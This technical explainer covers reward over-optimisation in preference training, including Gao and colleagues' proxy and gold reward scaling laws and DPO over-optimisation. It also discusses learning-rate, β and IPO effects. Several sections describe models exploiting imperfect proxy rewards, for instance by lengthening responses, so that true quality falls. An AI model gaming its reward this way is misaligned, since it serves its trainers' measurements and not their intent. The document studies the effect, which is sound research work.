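Measuring over-optimisation with human labellers is expensive, because the effects are small and each run requires many measurements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the labellers with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They used this model's output as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train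 smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a language model's responses against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The model's weights don't change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary ones, with a KL divergence of

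$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without any KL penalty.

One of their sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic like this, but their average over many prompts rises and then falls smoothly.

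With d = √KL and the reward set to zero for the starting model, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the β in the DPO loss. In both formulas, α governs the early gain and β governs the later decline. Each method has its own coefficients, which depend on factors such as the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on.

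### Where the gold reward turns down

Take α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, values chosen only for illustration.

| n | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where it is α²/(4β) = 0.8. Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples. The gold reward would return to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples per prompt, so best-of-n sampling over-optimises slowly.

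For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With the invented values α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20, and the gold reward there is 0.90. By a KL divergence of 64, it has dropped to 0.67. A modest increase in β to 0.25 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 7, almost two thirds lower, and reduces its height to 0.68. This can make results sensitive to hyperparameters, since a training length that suits one reward model may be far past the peak for another.

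The best-of-n formula passed a fairly demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less.

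KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimised the reward. It grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling and roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty. Reinforcement learning also needs much more KL divergence for the gold reward to peak and then fall. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold reward still depended only on the model's KL divergence from its starting point, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they left most PPO settings at their defaults.

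The main doubt about the experiment is that its gold reward comes from a model of the same family as the proxies. If both reward the same undesirable behaviour, optimisation can increase that behaviour without lowering the gold reward. The set-up also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want, so it probably understates over-optimisation in ordinary use.

### Why the reward falls instead of levelling off

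Random error in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting a response with a high proxy reward then selects for both quality and favourable noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a response that scores 2 above average on the proxy is on average only 1 above average on the gold reward. More optimisation still helps, because the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy reward.

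An actual decline requires the relation between the two rewards to change as the model moves. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then leads to answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. They attribute the β term mostly to such failures and part of the shortfall in α to noise. This is an interpretation of the curves, since they didn't vary the two sources of error separately.

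If the model has left the region where the proxy is accurate, one can collect new labels on its current responses and retrain the proxy. Assuming the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that doing this k times, over equal distances, adds βd log k to the gold reward. With the first set of numbers above, four rounds would lift the reward at d = 4.5 from 0.90 to about 2.1. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they point out that it has to break down for large k. The amount of data also limits how far the model can safely move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

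### The same curve without a reward model

DPO trains no separate reward model, so it isn't obvious what there is to over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, nevertheless found much the same curve. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which replaces the DPO loss with a hinge:

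$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max(0,\; 1 - \beta m)$$

They wrote IPO's loss as (βm − 1)², which is the earlier formula with β = 2τ, up to a constant factor. The pair from the first section has m = 13 and β = 0.1, so βm = 1.3. On this pair, DPO raises the margin further, SLiC has a loss of zero and leaves the margin unchanged, and IPO has a loss of 0.09 and lowers the margin.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. The models came from Pythia, an open family built for research, in three sizes: 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each first had SFT on the same task. The researchers then trained every combination of method and model size at seven values of β for one epoch, with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 128. In place of the gold reward, they used the win rate against human-written summaries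 of 256 held-out posts, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. A smaller β allowed the model to move further. The runs that moved furthest ended worse, but they had peaked after about a quarter of the epoch and then declined as the KL divergence kept rising. An epoch here is about 720 updates, so the best checkpoint came at around update 180, shortly after the learning rate finished its 150-update warm-up. Someone who looked only at the end of the run would conclude that such a β was bad, even though the same run had produced a better model earlier.

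Model size made a large difference. The 1B models reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models at the same β, and their win rates were low and began to decline almost at once. The 6.9B models were more resistant to over-optimisation. At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and over-optimised less, with little or no decline at 6.9B. DPO and SLiC over-optimised in similar ways. Since SLiC stops raising a pair's margin once it reaches the target, margins that grow without limit can't fully explain over-optimisation.

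With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a small dip between two checkpoints of one run could be due to chance. The evidence for a real decline is that the same rise and fall appears across methods, model sizes and values of β. The exact position of the peak is less certain because each run had only a few checkpoints.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence, but a curve quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well as the formula. The data are therefore evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as d increases, but not that DPO follows the same law as reinforcement learning.

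The models exploited response length, among other things. When Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference on response length, length explained more of the variation for smaller models and for runs held closer to the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one held close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature available. Length doesn't explain all of the over-optimisation, since DPO with a length penalty also over-optimised, perhaps more than ordinary DPO.

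These models are now small and old. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same pattern for DPO and SLiC on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024, with a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. The Qwen3 runs that ended below the SFT model in Mahadik and colleagues' grid may also have peaked and then declined, but a learning rate too high from the start could have had the same result. Aouad and colleagues also worked with Qwen3, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, but they selected among a fixed model's responses or reweighted them, so their experiments are more relevant to reward models than to DPO.

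### How DPO can over-optimise

DPO uses the same network as both language model and reward model. The implicit reward in its loss, β log(π/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$), therefore both scores a response and determines how likely the model is to produce it. If this reward is wrongly high for a response that appears in no preference pair, the model has already raised that response's probability. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model's errors affect the language model only through the responses it generates during training.

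The pairs do not rule out such errors. Each of the 92,000 pairs constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses. Many different models therefore reach the same loss, and some of them put most of their probability on responses that nobody compared.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt and three possible responses. Two labellers have compared the first two responses and disagreed, and nobody has evaluated the third. If the reference model gives all three the same probability, the loss is lowest whenever the first two responses are equally likely. A model that gives them 50% each therefore has the same minimum loss as one that gives them 1% each and the third response 98%, even if the third response is nonsense.

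The KL penalty in the original objective averages over everything the model generates, so it would have ruled out the second model. But in the DPO loss, β acts only through the pairs in the dataset.

This argument proves only that bad solutions exist. Whether training reaches them depends on how the network generalises from one response to another, because it can't set the probability of each response independently. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem, a tree with three choices at each step, using three demonstrations for SFT and one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability onto paths that appeared in none of the data, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The DPO results varied a lot between repetitions, which makes sense if many solutions have equally low loss. Because one preference pair is an extreme case,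 the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real run.

They also offer an explanation for why a small β is riskier. One can read a DPO model as assigning a value to each next token, and that value includes an estimate of how good the possible continuations are. Imagine three continuations that the reference model considers equally likely, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Their combined value is

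$$V = \beta \log\left(\tfrac{1}{3}e^{0/\beta} + \tfrac{1}{3}e^{0/\beta} + \tfrac{1}{3}e^{1/\beta}\right)$$

At β = 1 this is 0.45, not far above the plain average of 0.33. At β = 0.1 it is 0.89, close to the maximum. If the reward of 1 is a mistake about a continuation that never occurred in the data, a small β passes nearly all of the mistake back to the earlier tokens. The same problem occurs in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded actions and overestimates the value of actions missing from the record. This problem is consistent with the observation that runs with small β peak early and then decline, but Rafailov and colleagues didn't isolate it experimentally.

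### Why loss and pair accuracy mislead

By default, training software plots the loss and the pair accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Rafailov and colleagues compared both with the win rate. For DPO and SLiC, pair accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models both classified pairs better and wrote better summaries, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss did not predict win rate any better, whereas in pre-training and ordinary instruction tuning a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

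Accuracy and win rate can diverge because accuracy is measured on responses already in the dataset, while win rate is measured on what the model currently generates. In the example with three responses, moving 98% of the probability to the third changes almost every generated answer but leaves the margin on the pair unchanged.

The word "accuracy" is ambiguous in a second way, because a pair can have a positive margin while the model still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. In the earlier example, the log-probabilities start at −120 for the chosen response and −110 for the rejected one. If training brings these to −116 and −114, the margin is 8 and the pair counts as correct, but the rejected response is still about 7 times as likely as the chosen one. The order reverses only when the margin exceeds 10. Anyone who reports "90% accuracy" should therefore state whether it was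 computed by comparing log-ratios or log-probabilities.

The log-probability of the chosen response, a third curve that people watch, often falls during DPO even as the margin grows. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. In the version of the example that ended at −124 and −127, the chosen response became about 55 times less likely. Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability these two responses lose goes to other responses, and the DPO loss doesn't control which ones.

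Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall in the log-probability of the chosen responses is unavoidable in the standard pipeline, so it need not be a sign of damage. The reference model has usually had SFT on the chosen responses, so these look roughly like samples from the reference model itself. The average of log(π/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$) over samples from the reference model is minus a KL divergence (taken in the opposite direction from the usual one). Since a KL divergence can't be negative, the average starts at zero and drops below it when the model moves away from the reference, and on this view the fall measures how far the model has moved.

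Their measurements agree with this. As the chosen responses' log-probability on held-out data falls, the win rate again rises and then declines. The early part of the fall accompanies improvement and only the later part over-optimisation, so a practitioner can't tell when to stop from the log-probability curve alone. The argument is weaker when a stronger model wrote the chosen responses and the reference model had no SFT on them. The responses are then not typical samples from the reference model, so training could raise their probability on average, and a steady fall would be harder to dismiss.

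## Learning rate and training length

In the runs described so far, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model. How far the model moves depends largely on the learning rate and the number of updates, because of how the optimiser turns gradients into weight changes.

### How far a weight can move

Most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative of it. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, $\bar g$, and a running average of their squares, $\overline{g^2}$. With learning rate η, one update changes the weight by

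$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, the fraction is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the fraction is close to zero. Apart from brief spikes, the fraction stays between −1 and 1, so a weight can't move much further than η times the number of updates.

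Adam normalizes the scale of the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by ten changes almost nothing, whereas it would make each step of plain gradient descent ten times larger. The factor β in front of the DPO gradient mostly cancels for the same reason, so β acts mainly through how quickly each preference pair's gradient shrinks as the model fits that pair.

With 60,000 pairs and a batch size of 128, one epoch takes about 469 updates. A short linear warm-up followed by cosine decay to zero halves the limit, because the learning rate averages half its peak in both phases.

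| Run on 60,000 pairs | Updates | Limit on the movement of one weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 1×10⁻⁶, constant | 469 | 4.7×10⁻⁴ |
| Rate 1×10⁻⁶, warm-up and cosine decay | 469 | 2.3×10⁻⁴ |
| The same, two epochs | 938 | 4.7×10⁻⁴ |
| The same, one epoch at batch size 32 | 1,875 | 9.4×10⁻⁴ |
| Rate 1×10⁻⁵, batch size 128, one epoch, cosine decay | 469 | 2.3×10⁻³ |

These small distances can add up to a large change in a layer's output. A typical weight in a layer with 4,096 inputs is around 0.02, so the second run can change it by about 1%. If the inputs have size 1 and the original weights have random signs, the layer's output is typically about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.3. If all 4,096 weights move by 2.3×10⁻⁴ in the direction that raises this output, it rises by about 0.96. At a rate of 1×10⁻⁵, the same calculation gives 9.6, more than seven times the output's usual size. Real changes are smaller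 because gradients from different pairs often point in different directions, but this accumulation is why a rate of 1×10⁻⁶ can be enough to retrain a model and why raising it to 1×10⁻⁵ can ruin the model.

Batch size affects the size of each update as well as the number of updates. A larger batch averages out more noise, so successive gradients are more consistent and each Adam update reaches a larger fraction of its maximum size. When noise dominates, this fraction grows with the square root of the batch size, while the number of updates per epoch is inversely proportional to the batch size. In that case, to keep the overall drift the same, the learning rate must rise with the square root of the batch size, or 2.8-fold for a batch eight times larger.

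Supervised fine-tuning provides some evidence on how the best learning rate changes with batch size. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B on mathematics problems with plain LoRA and four variants of it. When the batch size rose eightfold, from 16 to 128, the best learning rate rose about 3.2-fold for each of the four variants and 5.6-fold for plain LoRA. They describe the relation as proportional, but the figures for the four variants are closer to square-root scaling. Their grid had only four rates per factor of ten, which is too coarse to determine the exact exponent.

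LoRA changes how far the weights move at a given learning rate because it trains two matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to the original weights. Normally B starts at zero and A at small random values, around 0.016 for a layer with 4,096 inputs. At rank 16, each entry of BA is a sum of 16 products. If every entry of B has moved by 2.3×10⁻⁴, that sum is at most 5.9×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit for full fine-tuning. If the signs of the products are random, the sum is nearer a sixteenth of the limit. With a scaling factor of 1, LoRA therefore needs a learning rate between 4 and 16 times as high to move the effective weights equally far.

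### Too low and too high

At a very low learning rate, the run ends before the weights have changed much. The margins stay near zero, the model writes almost the same text as the SFT model, and its win rate against that model stays near 50%. This failure is easy to mistake for a weak method. Ahrabian and colleagues found DPO runs that had learned nothing beyond the SFT model. Too low a learning rate may explain some of these, though high β probably explains others.

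Too high a learning rate does a different kind of damage. The gradient is reliable only near the current weights, so a large step can overshoot and impair the model's grammar, factual knowledge or ability to end an answer. These depend on the same weights that separate chosen from rejected responses, and the DPO loss has no term that protects them.

Small errors compound during generation. If each token has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a 300-token response has a 74% chance of containing no error. At 1% per token, that chance falls to 5%. A wrong token also puts the model in a context unlike its training data, which makes further errors more likely and can lead to repetition or text that never ends. The training loss may not reveal this, because training computes the log-probability of each token given the correct earlier tokens of a finished response.

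### Rates in published work

Published preference runs use quite different learning rates. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, searched eight rates for each of several methods. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, tried three when transferring preferences from English to five other languages.

| Source and models | Data and set-up | Rates tried | Rate used |
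|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, 7B to 8B models | UltraFeedback, batch 128 | 3×10⁻⁷ to 1×10⁻⁶ | Varied within this range |
| Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, Pythia 1B to 6.9B | 92,000 pairs of summaries, batch 128 | One value | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins*, its own methods on Llama 3.2 1B | HelpSteer3, 36,299 pairs, batch 128, full fine-tuning | 1, 2 and 5×10⁻⁶ | 1×10⁻⁶ |
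| The same paper, SPO-basic (a method without a reference model) | The same | 2 and 5×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁶ |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback prompts, batch 128, full fine-tuning | 1 to 8×10⁻⁶ | Not stated |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, in English and one other language | 5×10⁻⁷, 8×10⁻⁶ and 1×10⁻⁵ | 8×10⁻⁶ |

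The learning rates used range from 3×10⁻⁷ to 8×10⁻⁶, a factor of about 27. Part of this difference disappears when the number of updates is included by summing the learning rate over all updates, which gives the limit used here. The Pythia runs took about 720 updates at 5×10⁻⁷, for a limit of roughly 3×10⁻⁴. The HelpSteer3 runs took 150 updates with a constant rate after warm-up, for a limit of 1.4×10⁻⁴. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained their DPO baseline for two passes over about 5,400 pairs. Assuming a batch size of 128, that is 84 updates, and their decaying schedule gives a limit of 3.4×10⁻⁴. These three limits differ by a factor of about 2.4, although the learning rates differ by a factor of 16.

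The right learning rate also depends on the loss. Lee, Kim and colleagues weighted SFT on the chosen response at 0.8 and the preference term at 0.2. ORPO, whose loss is also mostly SFT, used the same rate of 8×10⁻⁶. SFT probably tolerates a higher learning rate than a pure preference loss, which can fall while both the chosen and rejected responses become less likely. Copying 8×10⁻⁶ from one of these recipes into a DPO run on 60,000 pairs means using a rate that suited a different loss, and perhaps a much shorter run.

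Some searches are also too narrow or too sparse to find the best rate. Lee, Kim and colleagues tried nothing between 5×10⁻⁷ and 8×10⁻⁶, so their choice mainly rules out the lowest value. SPO-basic was given the higher of the two rates tried for it, and an even higher one might have worked better. The highest rate Meng and colleagues tried, 1×10⁻⁶, was the lowest Chen and colleagues tried, although both groups trained models of similar size for one epoch at the same batch size, on responses to prompts from the same dataset. If the best rate for DPO in that setting is 5×10⁻⁷, Chen and colleagues couldn't have found it.

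### Two sweeps that seem to disagree

Chen and colleagues call preference methods "extremely sensitive to learning rates", especially DPO, IPO and SimPO without an added SFT term. They say this is why they searched so many rates, and they suspect that earlier work underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. However, they don't report benchmark scores for each rate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

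*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* reports scores from its sweep, which covers two versions of a method that requires a larger margin on pairs with a stronger stated preference and rescales the loss by a learned uncertainty for each prompt. The advantage-only (AO) version rescales only the reward difference, while the whole-residual (WR) version also rescales the required margin. Each run trained Llama 3.2 1B on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2 for one or two epochs, and a reward model compared the trained model's responses with those of one fixed DPO model. The table gives win rates in percent.

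| Learning rate | AO, 52 updates | AO, 104 updates | WR, 52 updates | WR, 104 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁶ | 54.7 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 60.3 |
| 2×10⁻⁶ | 56.9 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 53.1 |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 55.4 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 57.1 |

The results span ten points but show little pattern across learning rates and training lengths. Doubling the training length raised the WR score by 4 points at the lowest rate, lowered it by 5 at the middle rate and raised it by 7 at the highest. Scores at the three rates averaged 56.8, 55.9 and 54.3 over both methods and lengths. With 224 prompts, a single win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.3 points, while the standard deviation of all twelve results is 2.5. The runs share prompts and an opponent, so their errors are partly shared and some of the spread could be real. Still, all twelve confidence intervals overlap, so the sweep gives no good reason to choose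 1×10⁻⁶ with 104 updates over neighbouring settings.

The two papers also explored different distances. In the twelve runs, the limit on how far each weight can move ranges from 4×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁴. In the search by Chen and colleagues, with about 469 updates and cosine decay, it ranges from 2.3×10⁻⁴ to 1.9×10⁻³. Both reports would fit a pattern in which performance is flat at short distances and falls steeply at longer ones, but this is only a guess because the models, data and judges also differ.

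### When every method gets its own rate

A shared learning rate can make one method look better than another when neither is better. *Learning Rate Matters* shows this most thoroughly, though it concerns supervised fine-tuning. Lee, Ko and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results under a fixed learning rate and only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, searching learning rates across several orders of magnitude.

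One of the variants, PiSSA, starts the matrices A and B from the largest components of the pretrained weight matrix instead of from random values and zeros. These are some of the accuracies for Gemma 3 1B on mathematics at batch size 64, averaged over three runs:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 1.1×10⁻⁴ | 15.7 | 19.5 |
| 2.0×10⁻⁴ | 17.5 | **20.7** |
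| 6.3×10⁻⁴ | **20.5** | 19.1 |
| 1.1×10⁻³ | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| 3.6×10⁻³ | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| 6.3×10⁻³ | 0.0 | 0.3 |

At a learning rate of 1.1×10⁻⁴, PiSSA scored almost 4 points higher than plain LoRA, but at 1.1×10⁻³ plain LoRA scored more than 4 points higher. When each method used its best learning rate, the gap was 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs. On Qwen3 0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. The gaps were somewhat larger in other settings, up to 1.8 points on Llama 2 13B and 2.15 points on a coding task at a low rank.

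The table also shows that setting the learning rate too high hurts accuracy more than setting it too low. For plain LoRA, a rate about 30 times below the best still gives 9.1% accuracy, while a rate about six times above it gives 1.5%. Tuning the batch size didn't make up for a poor learning rate. With PiSSA's rate fixed at 2×10⁻⁵, the best of three batch sizes reached 16.1%, whereas tuning the rate at any one of those batch sizes reached about 20.6%.

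Lee, Ko and colleagues attribute the differences in best learning rate to the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum with curvature c, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηc, so the distance grows without limit when ηc is above 2. A starting point with ten times the curvature should therefore need a rate about ten times lower. On Qwen3 0.6B, PiSSA had about ten times the curvature of plain LoRA and needed a rate about ten times lower. But two other variants had up to 100 times the curvature of plain LoRA and needed a rate only about 18 times lower, so curvature at the start predicts the order of the best rates better than their values.

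This evidence applies to preference training only by analogy. The mechanism should carry over, since different losses and parametrisations also change how far a given learning rate moves a model, but the methods may not perform as similarly to one another. Mathematics problems have correct answers, and an SFT loss pulls the model towards good text, while a preference loss can keep falling as responses get worse. The result has exceptions even within supervised fine-tuning. Lee, Ko and colleagues point to LoRA-One, a variant they didn't test, whose developers reported a gain of about 2% over plain LoRA after a full sweep of learning rates.

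### Early stopping

Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the end of the run because it does better on held-out data. It seems the obvious remedy for runs that peak early, such as the small-β runs of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, which peaked after a quarter of an epoch. The DPO loss predicts the win rate poorly, so to choose a checkpoint, practitioners have to generate responses from several and have a judge score them.

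Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, scored four intermediate checkpoints each of SimPO and their own method on AlpacaEval 2. Their method adjusts SimPO's target margin for each pair according to how far the model has moved from the reference. Its length-controlled win rate fell as the KL divergence grew, although they describe the decline as modest. Four checkpoints are enough to show that the last one isn't automatically the best, but they locate a peak only roughly.

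Stopping a run halfway also differs from planning a shorter run. With 10% warm-up and cosine decay, a run has covered 78% of its distance limit by the midpoint, because most of the low-rate updates come at the end. A run planned for half as many updates covers only 50% of that limit in total. The stopped run also misses the final phase, in which small steps average out some noise from individual batches. Someone who finds a good checkpoint at the midpoint and reruns training with half the updates should therefore expect a different model, which has probably moved less.

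Many comparisons, including those in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* and by Lee, Kim and colleagues, avoid these choices by reporting the final checkpoint of every run. This prevents anyone from picking a lucky checkpoint, but it favours the method whose performance peaks nearest the chosen training length.

Chen and colleagues limit the drift directly instead. Across models trained with different hyperparameters, they found that the AlpacaEval win rate first rose and then fell as the chosen responses became less likely. They call the decline overfitting, but in single-epoch runs over-optimisation is the better description. Their remedy adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

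$$\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)} - \delta\right)$$

The chosen response's log-probability can fall by up to δ without penalty. In the earlier example, where it fell from −120 to −124, the penalty is 2λ when δ = 2 and zero when δ = 4.

With Mixtral 8x7B as judge, the penalty changed Llama 3.1 8B's final scores only slightly. DPO went from 73.1% to 74.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 80.5% to 79.3% on Arena-Hard. SimPO reached about the same AlpacaEval score with less drift. On Mistral 7B, however, SimPO's Arena-Hard score fell from 70.8% to 63.1%. The penalty also replaces the decision about when to stop training with another setting to tune, δ, for which Chen and colleagues tried five values per method.

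## The strength of regularisation: β and the KL penalty

Most preference training uses β to control how far the model drifts from its reference, rather than an extra penalty like that of Chen and colleagues. β multiplies the KL term in the objective that PPO and DPO share, but the two methods apply it to different responses. The same value can therefore keep one model close to its reference and let another drift almost without constraint.

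### What β acts on in PPO, GRPO and DPO

PPO computes the penalty on responses the model has just generated, so it applies to any response the model starts to produce, even if no one has compared that response with another. Suppose the model gives a response a log-probability of −100 and the reference model gives it −120. The log-ratio is 20, so at β = 0.1 PPO subtracts 2 from the reward. If the reward model scored the response at 1.5, the net reward is −0.5, and the update will probably make the response less likely.

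The effective strength of the KL penalty depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal model as halving β, so a coefficient tuned for one reward model may be wrong for another. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group before trading them off against the KL penalty. Rewards of 0.50 and 0.52 then produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1, so the penalty is much weaker per unit of original reward in the first case.

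In DPO, β acts only through the preference pairs, so a response with a log-ratio of 20 would produce no gradient unless it appeared in one. Within a pair, β restrains only the margin between the two log-ratios, so each response's probability can still move far from its value under the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection to both DPO and IPO.

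### The margin at which a pair stops pulling

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). Setting z = βm and applying the chain rule gives the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla_\theta m, \qquad \nabla_\theta m = \nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}$$

The reference model's log-probabilities drop out of $\nabla_\theta m$ because they don't depend on θ. This gradient of the margin gives the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and βσ(−βm) is the pair's weight.

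| β | Weight at m = 0 | Weight at m = 10 | Share of the initial weight left at m = 10 | Margin at which a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 | 95% | 294 |
| 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.0269 | 54% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0033 | 1.3% | 5.9 |

At a margin of 10, the weight is largest for β = 0.1, but this matters little in practice because Adam mostly cancels the leading factor β. The cancellation isn't exact, partly because many runs also clip gradients at a fixed size. The remaining factor is the share of its initial weight that a pair retains, so β mainly sets the margin at which the pair stops influencing the model.

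Adam also rescales the gradient when all the pairs' weights shrink together, so a pair's weight matters mostly in relation to the others. If one pair has a margin of 10 and another has a margin of −10, the second has 1.1 times the weight of the first at β = 0.01, 2.7 times at β = 0.1 and 148 times at β = 0.5. A high β concentrates training on pairs that the model still ranks contrary to their labels, some of which are wrong, while a low β weights all pairs almost equally. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO and a related method, ASFT, improved when they added a β to each.

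Response length matters too, because the margin m is a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 0.1 per token and lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount, the margin grows by 6 for two 30-token summaries and by 80 for two 400-token answers. At the same β, the loss on the long pair levels off much sooner. This may be partly why Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used a higher β for summarisation than for their other tasks.

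### The case for a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the KL penalty can lose its effect completely, whatever the value of β. The argument has four steps.

1. Labellers always prefer the chosen response to the rejected one, or at least they do in the data, so the observed probability of that preference is 1.
2. The Bradley–Terry model sets this probability equal to σ(Δr), where Δr is the difference in reward. σ(Δr) reaches 1 only if Δr is infinite.
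3. The optimal model multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by e^(Δr/β), relative to the reference model.
4. If Δr is infinite, so is this factor for every finite β. The rejected response ends up with a probability of zero, however likely it was under the reference model.

The regularisation weakens well before the preference becomes certain. For a preference probability p, the second and third steps combine into a factor of (p/(1−p))^(1/β). At β = 1, the odds rise fourfold if 80% of labellers agree and 99-fold if 99% do. For any fixed β, the factor grows without bound as p approaches 1.

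The first step is less extreme than it may seem, because many datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed probability is always 0 or 1. Even with three labellers per pair, if each has an 80% chance of choosing the better response, all three choose it about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that classic RLHF suffers less from this problem because the reward model underfits in practice. It assigns a finite reward difference where fitting the data exactly would require an infinite one, so the KL penalty can still counterbalance the reward. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

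IPO restores a finite gap by maximising the preference probability, which can't exceed 1, instead of its log-odds. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and the first always beats the second, then the first wins 75% of the time against an opponent drawn at random from the two, and the second wins 25%, counting a response against itself as a tie. The difference is 0.5, so the optimal model shifts the log-odds by 0.5/τ, which is the target 1/(2τ) in the IPO loss. This gives the preferred response a probability of 99.3% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10, whereas DPO's optimum gives it 100% at every β.

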